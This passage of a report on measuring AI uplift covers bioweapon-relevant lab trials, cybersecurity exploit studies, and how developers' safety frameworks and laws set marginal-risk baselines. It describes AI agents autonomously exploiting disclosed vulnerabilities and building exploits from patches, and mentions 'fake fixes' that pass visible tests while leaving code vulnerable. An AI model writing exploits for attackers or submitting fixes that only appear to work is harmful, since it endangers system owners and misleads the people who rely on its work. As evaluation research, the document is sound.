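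A crossover trial would probably be more informative than a novice trial about how much models help trained people, but it would not measure how many beginners can follow a published method. METR supports starting expert pilots now, but expects them to be harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight.

### What newer models may have changed

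As of early November 2026, no published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the novice comparison with 2026 models. Evidence about newer models comes mainly from tests without human participants.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials for assembling DNA had had a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task. The actual rate was 16%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. The 32% estimate is probably too high because, as noted earlier, those who planned well may also have been more skilled at the bench. Even if it were right, many people with workable plans would still have failed to produce the virus.

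OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. Interpreting data is closer than answering factual questions to the troubleshooting that beginners struggle with. But like other benchmarks, it tests the models alone, so it does not measure uplift.

After learning the results of the 2025 trial, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the analysis of the participants' conversations came out. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

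Repeating the trial would be expensive but feasible. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to cover the models released in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so one trial could test several models against the same internet-only group. Each new trial would still need its own controls, because people's search skills and the published material, including video, will have changed since 2025.

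## Cybersecurity tasks with published flaws, fixes and walkthroughs

The published solution to a cybersecurity task may be a working program, so a person with little skill may only have to find it and run it, whereas someone following a published laboratory method still has to learn the manual skill. The control group's success rate on a cybersecurity task therefore depends heavily on what others have published about the flaw.

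### What may be public about a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do things its owner doesn't want. An exploit is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of one. Several kinds of material about a vulnerability can become public, often at different times.

An advisory is a short notice that names the affected software and describes the flaw. Many of these flaws are listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. Someone who has read the advisory knows that the flaw exists but may still have to find it in the code and write an exploit.

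A fix reveals more because it shows what the developers changed. Anyone can compare the code before and after the fix if the software is open-source, but if it is closed-source, they can compare only the compiled programs, which takes specialist skill.

If a working exploit is public, someone attempting the task only has to recognise that it fits and get it to run. Security testers' standard tools include some ready-made exploits.

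A walkthrough explains how to solve a training exercise. Security students practise on deliberately flawed systems and in capture-the-flag competitions, where participants prove they have solved a task by finding a hidden piece of text (the flag). Competitors often post their solutions afterwards, and anyone who finds one for the same exercise can follow it.

The next table uses invented figures for one group of participants and one model.

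| Most useful public material | Work left to the participant | Internet only | With a model | Gain | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Find the flaw and write an exploit | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6 |
| Advisory | Locate the flaw and write an exploit | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 6 |
| Advisory and fix | Write an exploit | 15% | 50% | 35 points | 3.33 |
| Working exploit | Find it and run it | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 1.21 |
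| Walkthrough | Find it and follow it | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.06 |

The gain is 5 points when nothing is public, because the task is too hard, and also when a full walkthrough is public, because the task is then too easy. If readers know only that a study's control group had web access, they can't tell which row applies. The row can also change during a study if someone publishes an exploit for a flaw that previously had only an advisory.

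For people who repair software, the developers' fix is the solution, and an exploit mainly helps them test whether their own repair works.

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 18 recent public security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built 8 working exploits from them without human help. For comparison, Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities with public fixes took a month or more to exploit. That baseline predates modern AI systems, but it covers different flaws. A month may also include weeks when nobody was working on an exploit, so the figure doesn't show how long a skilled person would need. Having specialists work from the same 18 patches would give a much better comparison.

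### The 2024 dispute over disclosed flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents could exploit real "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly disclosed flaws that a system's owner hasn't yet patched. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes a series of actions by itself.

Fang and colleagues reproduced 15 one-day vulnerabilities in an isolated environment. Their agent, built on GPT-4, had a terminal, a web browser and web search results. When given the CVE description, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of individual attempts succeeded. Without the description, it exploited only one (7%). Nine other models failed on every flaw even with the description, and two open-source vulnerability scanners found none. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 agents could exploit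 one-day vulnerabilities autonomously, and that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

Ten days later, Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, objected that the agent might have found existing exploits online. He had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Most were only a few lines long. He accepted that an agent that finds and applies such code is useful for automation, but saw no evidence that GPT-4 could write exploits itself.

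Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts for ethical reasons and at OpenAI's request. They also did not publish the agent's code or output, so outsiders couldn't check which pages the agent had opened.

The drop from 87% to 7% without the description could mean either that the agent writes its own exploits and needs the description to locate the flaw, or that it looks exploits up and needs the description to know what to search for. To distinguish these explanations, the agent has to be tested with the description but without web search.

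| What the agent has | If it mainly uses published exploits | If it mainly writes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Description and web search | High success | High success |
| Description, no web search | Low success | High success |
| Web search, no description | Low success | Low success |

Rohlf proposed giving GPT-4 only a flaw's description, with no web search. He tried this by hand on one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. One test is very little evidence, and he didn't use the researchers' agent, which could try things and react to the results.

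Running the agent on all 15 flaws with and without search would have been a much better test. If the agent had lost at least six of its 13 successes without search and gained no new ones, the difference would have been significant at the 5% level. A smaller loss would have been inconclusive. Researchers could also have compared the agent's results on flaws with and without a public exploit, or checked its logs to see what it had downloaded.

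The published results give weak evidence both for and against the agent being able to write exploits without help from public ones. The agent exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found exploits for 11, so it succeeded on at least two for which he had found none. It could still have had help with these, since he may have missed an exploit, and one flaw came from an academic paper that studied the attack. Without the description, however, the agent correctly identified five of the flaws but exploited only one of them. An agent that was good at writing exploits might be expected to exploit more of the five, although identifying a flaw may give it less detail than a full description does.

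The original paper already contained part of a reply. Fang and colleagues pointed out that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, and that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The publication dates make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation for those 11, but they don't address Rohlf's objection, which was about web search.

The group's later work addresses a different part of the criticism, the weak result when the agent had no description of the flaw. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues acknowledge that earlier agents performed poorly on real flaws they didn't know about in advance, and report that teams of agents can exploit some of them. But a flaw can be unknown to an agent and still have a published exploit, so what the agent can search for still matters.

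The study had no human participants, so it could not have measured uplift even if it had settled how the agent succeeded. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with the agent and would cost $25 with a security expert, assuming the expert worked for half an hour at $50 an hour. The expert may need much less time if a working exploit is public. Ten minutes of work would cost $8.33, slightly less than the agent. To find out what the agent adds, researchers would have to time people given the same descriptions and web access as the agent.

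The 15 flaws may also have varied a lot in how much new work they required. A researcher Gregory (2024) interviewed for IBM said that "one-day" could cover anything from a flaw very similar to past ones to a totally new one.

Similar confusion arose in 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE tested cheaper models on flaws that Mythos had already found, and some people took the results as evidence that Mythos was nothing special. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE had asked the models to describe how an exploit might work, not to build and test one. The models were also shown where to look, which helps considerably, much as having the advisory does. The study therefore did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws when searching a large codebase.

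### Meta's study of attackers with and without a model

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) studied 62 volunteers recruited from Meta's employees. Half were experts in offensive security, the practice of attacking systems to test them, and half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts.

Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack from the training site Hack The Box, with search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour on another of the site's attacks, of similar difficulty, and were encouraged to use Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The researchers divided each attack into phases and recorded how many phases each volunteer completed and how long each phase took.

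With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and were about nine minutes faster per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases and were less than two minutes faster. None of the differences in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished either exercise. Experts had mixed opinions of the model.

Everyone did the exercise without a model first, so by the time they used the model they had an extra hour of practice. If practice and the model simply add up, then:

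gain when people start without the model = model's effect + practice

gain when people start with the model = model's effect − practice

Suppose novices complete an average of two phases in their first hour and 2.4 in their second, and the model has no effect. In Meta's design, where novices used the model only in the second hour, it would appear to increase the number of completed phases by 20%, close to the 22% that the study found. If half the novices had started with the model, that half would have shown a loss of 0.4 phases and the other half a gain of 0.4, giving the correct average effect of zero.

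Practice could also explain why novices seemed to gain and experts didn't, since an hour of practice probably teaches an expert very little. The study doesn't show whether this happened or the model really does help novices more. A group of novices who did both exercises without the model could have shown how much novices improve with practice alone.

Wan and colleagues list the earlier practice among several possible distortions. Others could have lowered the measured effect: the second hour sometimes ran into volunteers' scheduled meetings, and some volunteers were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output. So the model's true effect on novices could be larger or smaller than 22%. The sample was also small. A study that compares 31 people with themselves has an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if that change is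 at least half the standard deviation of the individual changes.

The paper doesn't report whether volunteers could look up a walkthrough. Walkthroughs of many Hack The Box exercises are online, so volunteers could in principle have found the whole solution with a search engine. If a walkthrough for these exercises had been permitted and easy to find, it would be surprising that no novice finished. The volunteers may have had no walkthrough to find, been told not to use one, or considered it cheating. Each possibility gives a different baseline, and the result applies only to the one that was true of this study.

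### A novice and last year's competitors

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one novice for almost a year. She was a computer science student and a co-author of the paper, with about six years of work experience in systems engineering but none in hacking. She used Cybersecurity AI, an agent framework that connects language models to security testing tools, and mostly ran it with Claude models from 2024 and early 2025.

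The researchers compared her results on five exercises from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge with those of 29 people who had tried that year's exercises and answered a survey.

| Exercise | Respondents who tried it and solved it | Respondents' mean time | Novice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 89% of 18 | 1.8 hours | Solved in 7 hours |
| Cyber-Gateway | 100% of 7 | 0.8 hours | Solved in 1 hour |
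| Nokia | 100% of 10 | 2.3 hours | Solved in 1 hour |
| KDF_Dream | 25% of 4 | 3.3 hours | Not solved after 10 hours |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 50% of 4 | 7.7 hours | Solved in 4 hours |

Schachner and Wachter conclude that she performed within the range of intermediate competitors on several exercises. That is impressive for someone new to the field, but it isn't an estimate of uplift, because nobody knows how she would have done without the AI. She had also practised on exercises from another competition beforehand.

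The survey respondents are a poor substitute for a control group. Only about a fifth called themselves beginners, and people who enjoyed the competition or did well may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also reported their times from memory. Most had used AI for security testing before, so some may have used it on these exercises.

The groups may also have had access to different published material. People competing in the original event would normally have had no solutions, but competitors could have posted theirs by the time the novice attempted the exercises. The paper doesn't say whether she was allowed to look for them. If she was, her results combine the effect of AI help with that of any published solutions. A fairer comparison would give other novices the reconstructed exercises in the same month, with the same rules about walkthroughs.

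### Developers repairing vulnerable code

Larger experiments have mostly asked people to write new code, for which there may be no single published solution. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Perry and colleagues studied 47 people and found that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet rated their code as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences among 58 people on a single task. Asare and colleagues studied 25 people and found that GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems.

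Some human studies of cybersecurity may never be published. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with practitioners, across all fields, and three were not expected to be published because of proprietary or security concerns. One practitioner working on a cybersecurity study said that a big challenge was making the lab environments for its "proxy attackers" realistic enough.

Biolo and colleagues plan to have 60 freelance developers repair vulnerable Python code with and without a model. Developers will have up to half an hour per task and won't be told the type of flaw or where it is. After two training tasks, each developer will do four test tasks, alternating between working with and without the model. One group will start without it, and the other will start with it. This crossover design means that steady improvement from practice will cancel out in the average, unlike in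 Meta's study.

The cancellation works only for the test tasks as a whole. The two training tasks involve the same types of flaw as two of the four test tasks, so developers will already have practised something similar. This could raise success in both conditions and leave less room for the model to improve it.

A repair must pass tests the developer can see and further security tests that stay hidden until the final submission. The hidden tests catch what the researchers call fake fixes, which pass the visible functional tests but leave the code vulnerable.

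The researchers have reported a pilot with eight PhD students, a 20-minute limit and a small model, GPT-4o mini. Each student did four test tasks, so there were 16 attempts in each condition.

| Outcome | Web only | Web and model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed all tests, including security | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mean time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

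The success rates differ by one attempt. People using the model were faster on average, even though more of them ran out of time. If timed-out attempts are counted as 20 minutes each, the rest averaged about 9 minutes with the model and 13.6 without it. The model may have helped people finish the easier tasks sooner without helping with the hard ones, but the pilot is too small to tell.

Participants could use the web in both conditions, and the tasks come from open-source projects, so a developer who recognised the code could have looked up the project's own fix. Finding the fix would be difficult without knowing the project or the type of flaw, though searching for a distinctive function name might be enough. The model could also help by naming the type of flaw to search for.

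After the pilot, the researchers disabled copy and paste in the tasks without a model, to make it harder for participants to break the rule against using one. This also hinders legitimate searching, because participants have to retype error messages into a search engine and published fixes into their code, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. Some of the model's measured advantage may therefore come from being able to paste. Disabling copy and paste in both conditions would avoid this, but would make the model less convenient than it normally is.

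### Flaws disclosed before and after training

Researchers compare a model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended, because the model can't have memorised an exploit that didn't exist by then. A large drop on the later flaws suggests that memorisation helped with the earlier ones.

Fang and colleagues' agent exploited all four of the earlier flaws and nine of the 11 later ones (82%). Even if disclosure date made no difference, both failures would be among the later flaws about 52% of the time, so the result is compatible with no memorisation or with quite a lot. Fang and colleagues also report that without the description the agent identified 55.6% of the later flaws. That is five out of nine, not six out of 11 (54.5%), so they may have counted only the later flaws that the agent had exploited with the description.

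Web search can hide the effect of memory altogether, as these invented success rates show.

| When the flaw became public | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training data ended | 80% | 60% |
| After the training data ended | 75% | 20% |

In this example, the model remembers material about the older flaws and looks up material about the newer ones. With search, it does almost as well on the newer flaws as on the older ones, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that it doesn't depend on published solutions. Without search, its success rate falls by 40 points. Its 20% success rate on the newer flaws without search is the best indication of what it can do without remembering or looking up such material, though it may still have learned from similar flaws in older software.

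The comparison also assumes that earlier and later flaws are equally difficult. They may come from different software, or the researchers may have had more trouble reproducing the old ones and kept only the easy cases. A second model whose training data ended later can help to check this. If neither model has web search:

estimated effect of memory = newer model's advantage on flaws disclosed between the two dates − its advantage on flaws disclosed after both

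Suppose the newer model scores 35 points higher than the older one on flaws published between their training cutoffs, which only the newer model could have memorised, and 20 points higher on flaws that neither could have memorised. The estimated effect of memorisation is then 15 points. This estimate depends on the newer model's general improvement being the same for both sets of flaws.

A flaw that looks too new for the model may still have left traces in its training data, because developers may publish a fix in an open-source project months before anyone issues an advisory. Two of Fang and colleagues' 11 later flaws have CVE numbers from 2023, although their entries appeared in 2024.

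In a human study, the disclosure date affects the control group as well. People have had more time to publish explanations and exploits for older flaws, so an internet-only group may do better on them. Measured uplift could therefore be smaller on old flaws than on new ones, even if the model has memorized a great deal about the old ones.

Researchers can avoid these problems by using flaws that nobody has published. In *ZeroDayBench*, agents must find and patch 22 novel vulnerabilities in open-source code. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve the tasks autonomously, but all three are older than Claude Mythos Preview. If people attempted the same tasks, a control group with web access would find general guidance but no fix or exploit to copy. Such a study would measure how much a model helps people find and repair new flaws. It would provide little evidence about attacks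 on systems whose owners have not installed a published fix, because those attackers can start from public material.

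## Whether the baseline may include AI

An internet-only control group used to work without AI. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and many web pages contain text written by chatbots, so researchers who want a comparison without AI have to exclude it deliberately. Developers setting safety thresholds similarly have to choose whether to compare a new model with a world without AI or with one where people already have other models.

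### AI use in the control group

Control contamination is the use of AI by control participants, whether or not they mean to use it. A participant may open a chatbot despite the rules, or read the summary at the top of a results page without thinking of it as AI. Someone who avoids both may still open an article that a model wrote. Researchers can block chatbot sites and AI summaries, but they can't filter out every AI-written page because such pages have no reliable marker. Restricting people to archived pages from before a certain date would exclude AI-written text, but also everything people have written since.

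Active Site used filters on both the network and the participants' devices in its laboratory trial, but four of the 76 controls still reported some AI use. Scale AI and SecureBio relied on instructions and logging in their study of written tasks. Filters prevent forbidden use, while logs only let researchers find it afterwards. Neither covers a phone that the researchers don't control.

Active Site's figure could be too low, because people who break a rule have a reason to hide it. It could also exaggerate the problem, since "some use" may mean a single question.

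Contamination makes the measured gain smaller. As before, let T be the treatment group's success rate and C the rate of controls who have no AI. If a share *c* of the controls gets the full benefit of the model, those people succeed at rate T instead of C:

measured control rate = (1 − c) × C + c × T

measured gain = T − measured control rate = (1 − c) × (T − C)

In the invented software study, 70% of participants succeed with the new model and 40% with only the internet. The table shows how the results change as more of the internet-only group uses the model.

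| Controls who get the full benefit | Measured control rate | Measured gain | Success ratio | Participants needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 30 points | 1.75 | 40 |
| 10% | 43% | 27 points | 1.63 | 50 |
| 25% | 47.5% | 22.5 points | 1.47 | 72 |
| 50% | 55% | 15 points | 1.27 | 160 |

If half of the controls use the model, the measured gain halves, but the study needs four times as many people to detect it.

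Four of Active Site's 76 controls (5.3%) reported using a model, and contamination on that scale makes little difference. Even if all four got the full benefit, the gain in growing cells would have been about 14.3 percentage points without their model use, instead of 13.5. Contamination also can't explain why slightly fewer people with models completed the core laboratory sequence, because it can shrink a gain towards zero but can't turn it into a loss.

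The Scale AI and SecureBio result is a little harder to judge because 22.1% of controls' notes contained apparent model refusals. These may be misclassifications, or those controls may have used models against the rules. If all of them had used models and benefited fully, the true gain would have been about 15 percentage points instead of 12, which would not change the study's conclusion.

Dividing the measured gain by (1 − c) would recover the true gain if the controls who used AI were typical of the group. They may not be, since people are more likely to break the rules when they are stuck. Suppose the true gain is 30 points and 40 of 100 controls can complete the task unaided. If 20 of the other 60 use a chatbot and 10 of them succeed, the control rate rises to 50% and the measured gain falls to 20 points. Dividing by 0.8 gives only 25 points. Excluding the 20 rule-breakers doesn't help,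 because all 40 people who can do the task unaided are among the remaining 80, so the control rate is still 50%.

AI summaries in search results probably help much less than a full model, but they reach nearly everyone. If the summaries gave every control participant a fifth of the model's benefit, the 30-point gain would shrink to 24 points, the same drop as if a fifth of the controls had used the model itself. This 6-point drop is an error only if the researchers meant to compare the model with a web without AI. If they want to know what the model adds for people who search the web as it is today, the summaries belong in the control condition, and blocking them would overstate the gain.

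### Marginal risk and five small steps

The same choice arises when a developer decides whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Marginal risk is measured relative to a baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how often to expect them. Their possible baselines include human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

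Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline excludes it, for example by assuming 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

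Whether the baseline includes AI can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In a hypothetical example, 10% of people complete a task without AI, and each of five successive models raises the success rate by 4 percentage points.

| Best model available | Success rate | Gain over previous model | Success ratio to previous model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | – | – |
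| Model 1 | 14% | 4 points | 1.40 | 4 points |
| Model 2 | 18% | 4 points | 1.29 | 8 points |
| Model 3 | 22% | 4 points | 1.22 | 12 points |
| Model 4 | 26% | 4 points | 1.18 | 16 points |
| Model 5 | 30% | 4 points | 1.15 | 20 points |

A rule that requires stronger safeguards at a gain of 10 points would apply from Model 3 onwards with a pre-AI baseline but never with a post-AI baseline, even though three times as many people succeed with Model 5 as succeeded without AI. A rule based on the success ratio would become harder to trigger with every release, because each model would be compared with a higher success rate than the last model was.

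Small studies make this worse. By the usual approximation, a study needs about 1,030 people per group to detect the step from 10% to 14%, and nearly 2,000 to detect the step from 26% to 30%. Detecting the whole rise from 10% to 30% takes about 59 per group. A developer running studies of ordinary size could therefore find no significant difference between successive models five times in a row, while a study of the same size whose control group had no AI would probably find a large gain.

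The total gain is the same whether one company releases all five models or five companies release one each. A stricter limit on each release does not solve the problem either. If the rule allowed only 3 points per release, developers could publish ten models that each add 2 points and reach the same total in the same time. A limit on the gain per year would prevent this, but it would have to cover all developers together. Otherwise, ten companies could each use the full allowance.

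### What developers compare their models with

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, documents that set out when a model needs extra safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models in their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The table's entries for Anthropic and OpenAI take account of what they published in 2026. The wording for the other four comes from their 2025 frameworks, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and in a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all six companies. Later revisions may have changed that wording.

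| Developer | Baseline for judging a model's danger | Public information | Competitors' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 (biology and chemistry) | A model with minimal advantage over it stays in the lowest tier | Can justify weaker safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic | Best AI models of 2023 (novel chemical and biological weapons) | Not mentioned in the threshold | Can support a decision to go ahead, with extra approval |
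| Google DeepMind | No generative AI (CBRN) | Not mentioned in the threshold | Can justify weaker security for the model |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, no year | Part of existing resources | Included: the threat must depend on "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information | A model that only repeats it is low risk | Includes current open-weights models |
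| Amazon | Other public research or existing tools, no year | Included | Not stated, but "existing tools" could cover them |

The fixed baselines in the first three rows differ in whether they include AI. OpenAI's baseline year is 2021, before ChatGPT, so a matching control group would have no chatbot. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a 2023 baseline that explicitly includes that year's best models, one of which was GPT-4. People with the web and GPT-4 would therefore be a suitable control group for Anthropic's threshold, although they were the treatment group in OpenAI's 2024 study. Google DeepMind's wording excludes generative AI but doesn't fix a year, so the baseline can still reflect other changes over time.

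Suppose 10% of people could complete a task with the tools of 2021. By 2026, better videos and tutorials have raised this to 16% for people who use no AI, and a new model raises it to 30%. The gain is 20 points over the tools of 2021 but 14 points over today's tools without AI, and the 6-point difference comes from the better videos and tutorials. The Frontier Model Forum similarly criticizes fixed baselines for failing to reflect that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A developer that applies the 2021 standard by recruiting a control group today will probably measure a gain closer to 14 points, since the controls can watch the newer videos.

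OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, keeps 2021 as the reference year. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's example is help that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or from manuals. A model can therefore reach this tier even on a task with a public solution, if novices can't find or use that solution.

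The cyber tiers have no reference year. A model is in the second tier if it removes "existing bottlenecks" for small organisations that want to carry out more attacks. One could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once another company's model has removed it, so OpenAI's baseline for cybersecurity may change even though its baseline for biology doesn't.

Several developers use one baseline to judge how dangerous a model is and another to decide how well to protect it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a 2021 baseline to decide whether a model's biological capabilities count as High, but lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce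 the change. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind similarly judges the threat against a world without generative AI, but may lower a model's security level if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security. The Frontier Model Forum quoted a version of this clause earlier in 2025 that referred instead to widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks, a condition the later wording omits.

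Meta's standard is the most dependent on what others have released. A model reaches its critical threshold only if the threat would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and either is enough to make a threat possible. If one model were removed, people could still use the other. On a literal reading, neither model is critical, even though the threat would not occur if neither had been released. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the standard in practice.

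Amazon's wording doesn't make clear whether the baseline may include AI. In its planning study with Nemesys Insights, the control group had a traditional search engine, which suggests that Amazon intended a comparison without AI.

Anthropic gave competitors a larger role in its policy in 2026. The 2025 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

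Under the July 2026 version, if Anthropic thinks industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" more narrowly than most writers, to mean the argument that its own systems matter less given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small.

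Comparison with competitors can also make Anthropic's standards stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay its own models until it can.

OpenAI also still belongs in GovAI's count. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and in September it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The competitor clause may not last, though. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach.

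### When the law leaves out public information

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legal definition of that risk leaves out information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. (Foundation models are the general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar systems.)

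Because the alternative source can't be a foundation model, a developer can't argue that information is already available from a rival's chatbot. In this respect the law has a pre-AI baseline. But the law sets no cutoff date, so the baseline rises whenever someone publishes something new, which may include AI output. If a person posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the source is arguably now a website, and other models could repeat the answer without adding to the risk as the law defines it. A court might instead look at where the text came from, but readers often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it.

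How the exclusion applies to a model that makes public material usable depends mainly on the words "substantially similar form". A model that repeats a published railway timetable adds nothing that would count under the law. An itinerary pieced together from several public sources is harder to classify. If a violin student sends a recording of themselves playing a sonata and asks what went wrong, the model's reply has no public equivalent, even though the score and general advice are free online.

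A plain-language explanation of a technical document falls between these cases. A developer could argue that it gives the same information in different words. But the new wording may be what lets a beginner succeed, and then the form is not similar in the respect that matters. The law also counts expert-level assistance with weapons among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe. Assistance can include choosing the right document, adapting it and answering follow-up questions, so a model arguably provides it even when every fact it mentions is public. How a court would draw the line is uncertain.

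The legal test compares a model's output with public documents, while an uplift study compares how well people perform with and without the model. If the new model in the invented software study only restates the maintainers' page, its output probably falls under the exclusion, even though access to the model raises the success rate from 40% to 70%. Comparing the model group with the supplied-solution control is closer to the legal test, and that gain was only 10 points. A developer that relied on the exclusion could therefore leave out most of the uplift found in its own internet-only comparison.

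An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have excluded harms from information that was reasonably accessible to the public "by an ordinary person" from other sources. Under that wording, accessibility depended on the reader as well as the document, so a paper that only specialists could find might not have counted.

New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so similar questions are likely to arise there after the act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead describes the danger from chemical and biological weapons partly as significantly lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors, and OpenAI repeats this wording in its governance framework. This description fits uplift better than California's exclusion does, because a model can lower a barrier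 by making public material easier to use.

The code also requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, but the passage METR quotes on this sets no reference year. Williams and colleagues think the code seems to let a developer compare its model with open models when deciding how well to secure it against theft. They find it less clear whether the developer may do the same for other safeguards.

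### The argument over a moving baseline

A post-AI baseline changes with every release. The main argument for using one is that it shows the effect of a single decision. In the five-model example, a developer that withholds Model 5 while Model 4 remains available keeps the success rate at 26% instead of 30%. The relevant effect for that developer is therefore 4 percentage points. It can't bring the rate back to 10% because it doesn't control the other models. Only someone who could restrict all five models, such as a government, could undo the whole gain of 20 percentage points.

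Fixed standards may also be hard to keep. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain them without industry-wide or international standards. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

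But every developer can make the same argument. Each of the five contributes only 4 points, so each can reasonably call its own contribution small, and none is responsible for the 16 points the others add. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual build-up "risk creep". Alaga and Chen also object that each model can look incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all the owners liable. A developer might make the same argument, that it can't prevent harm by acting alone, but these courts don't accept it from the mine owners.

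Another objection is that developers know too little about each other's models. To justify weaker safeguards, a company would have to show that a competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully add to the total risk. Anthropic was not certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it seems unlikely that a company could judge a competitor's model with confidence. Competitors may keep some safeguards secret, and published test results may not be comparable. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate a competitor's capabilities and underrate its safeguards.

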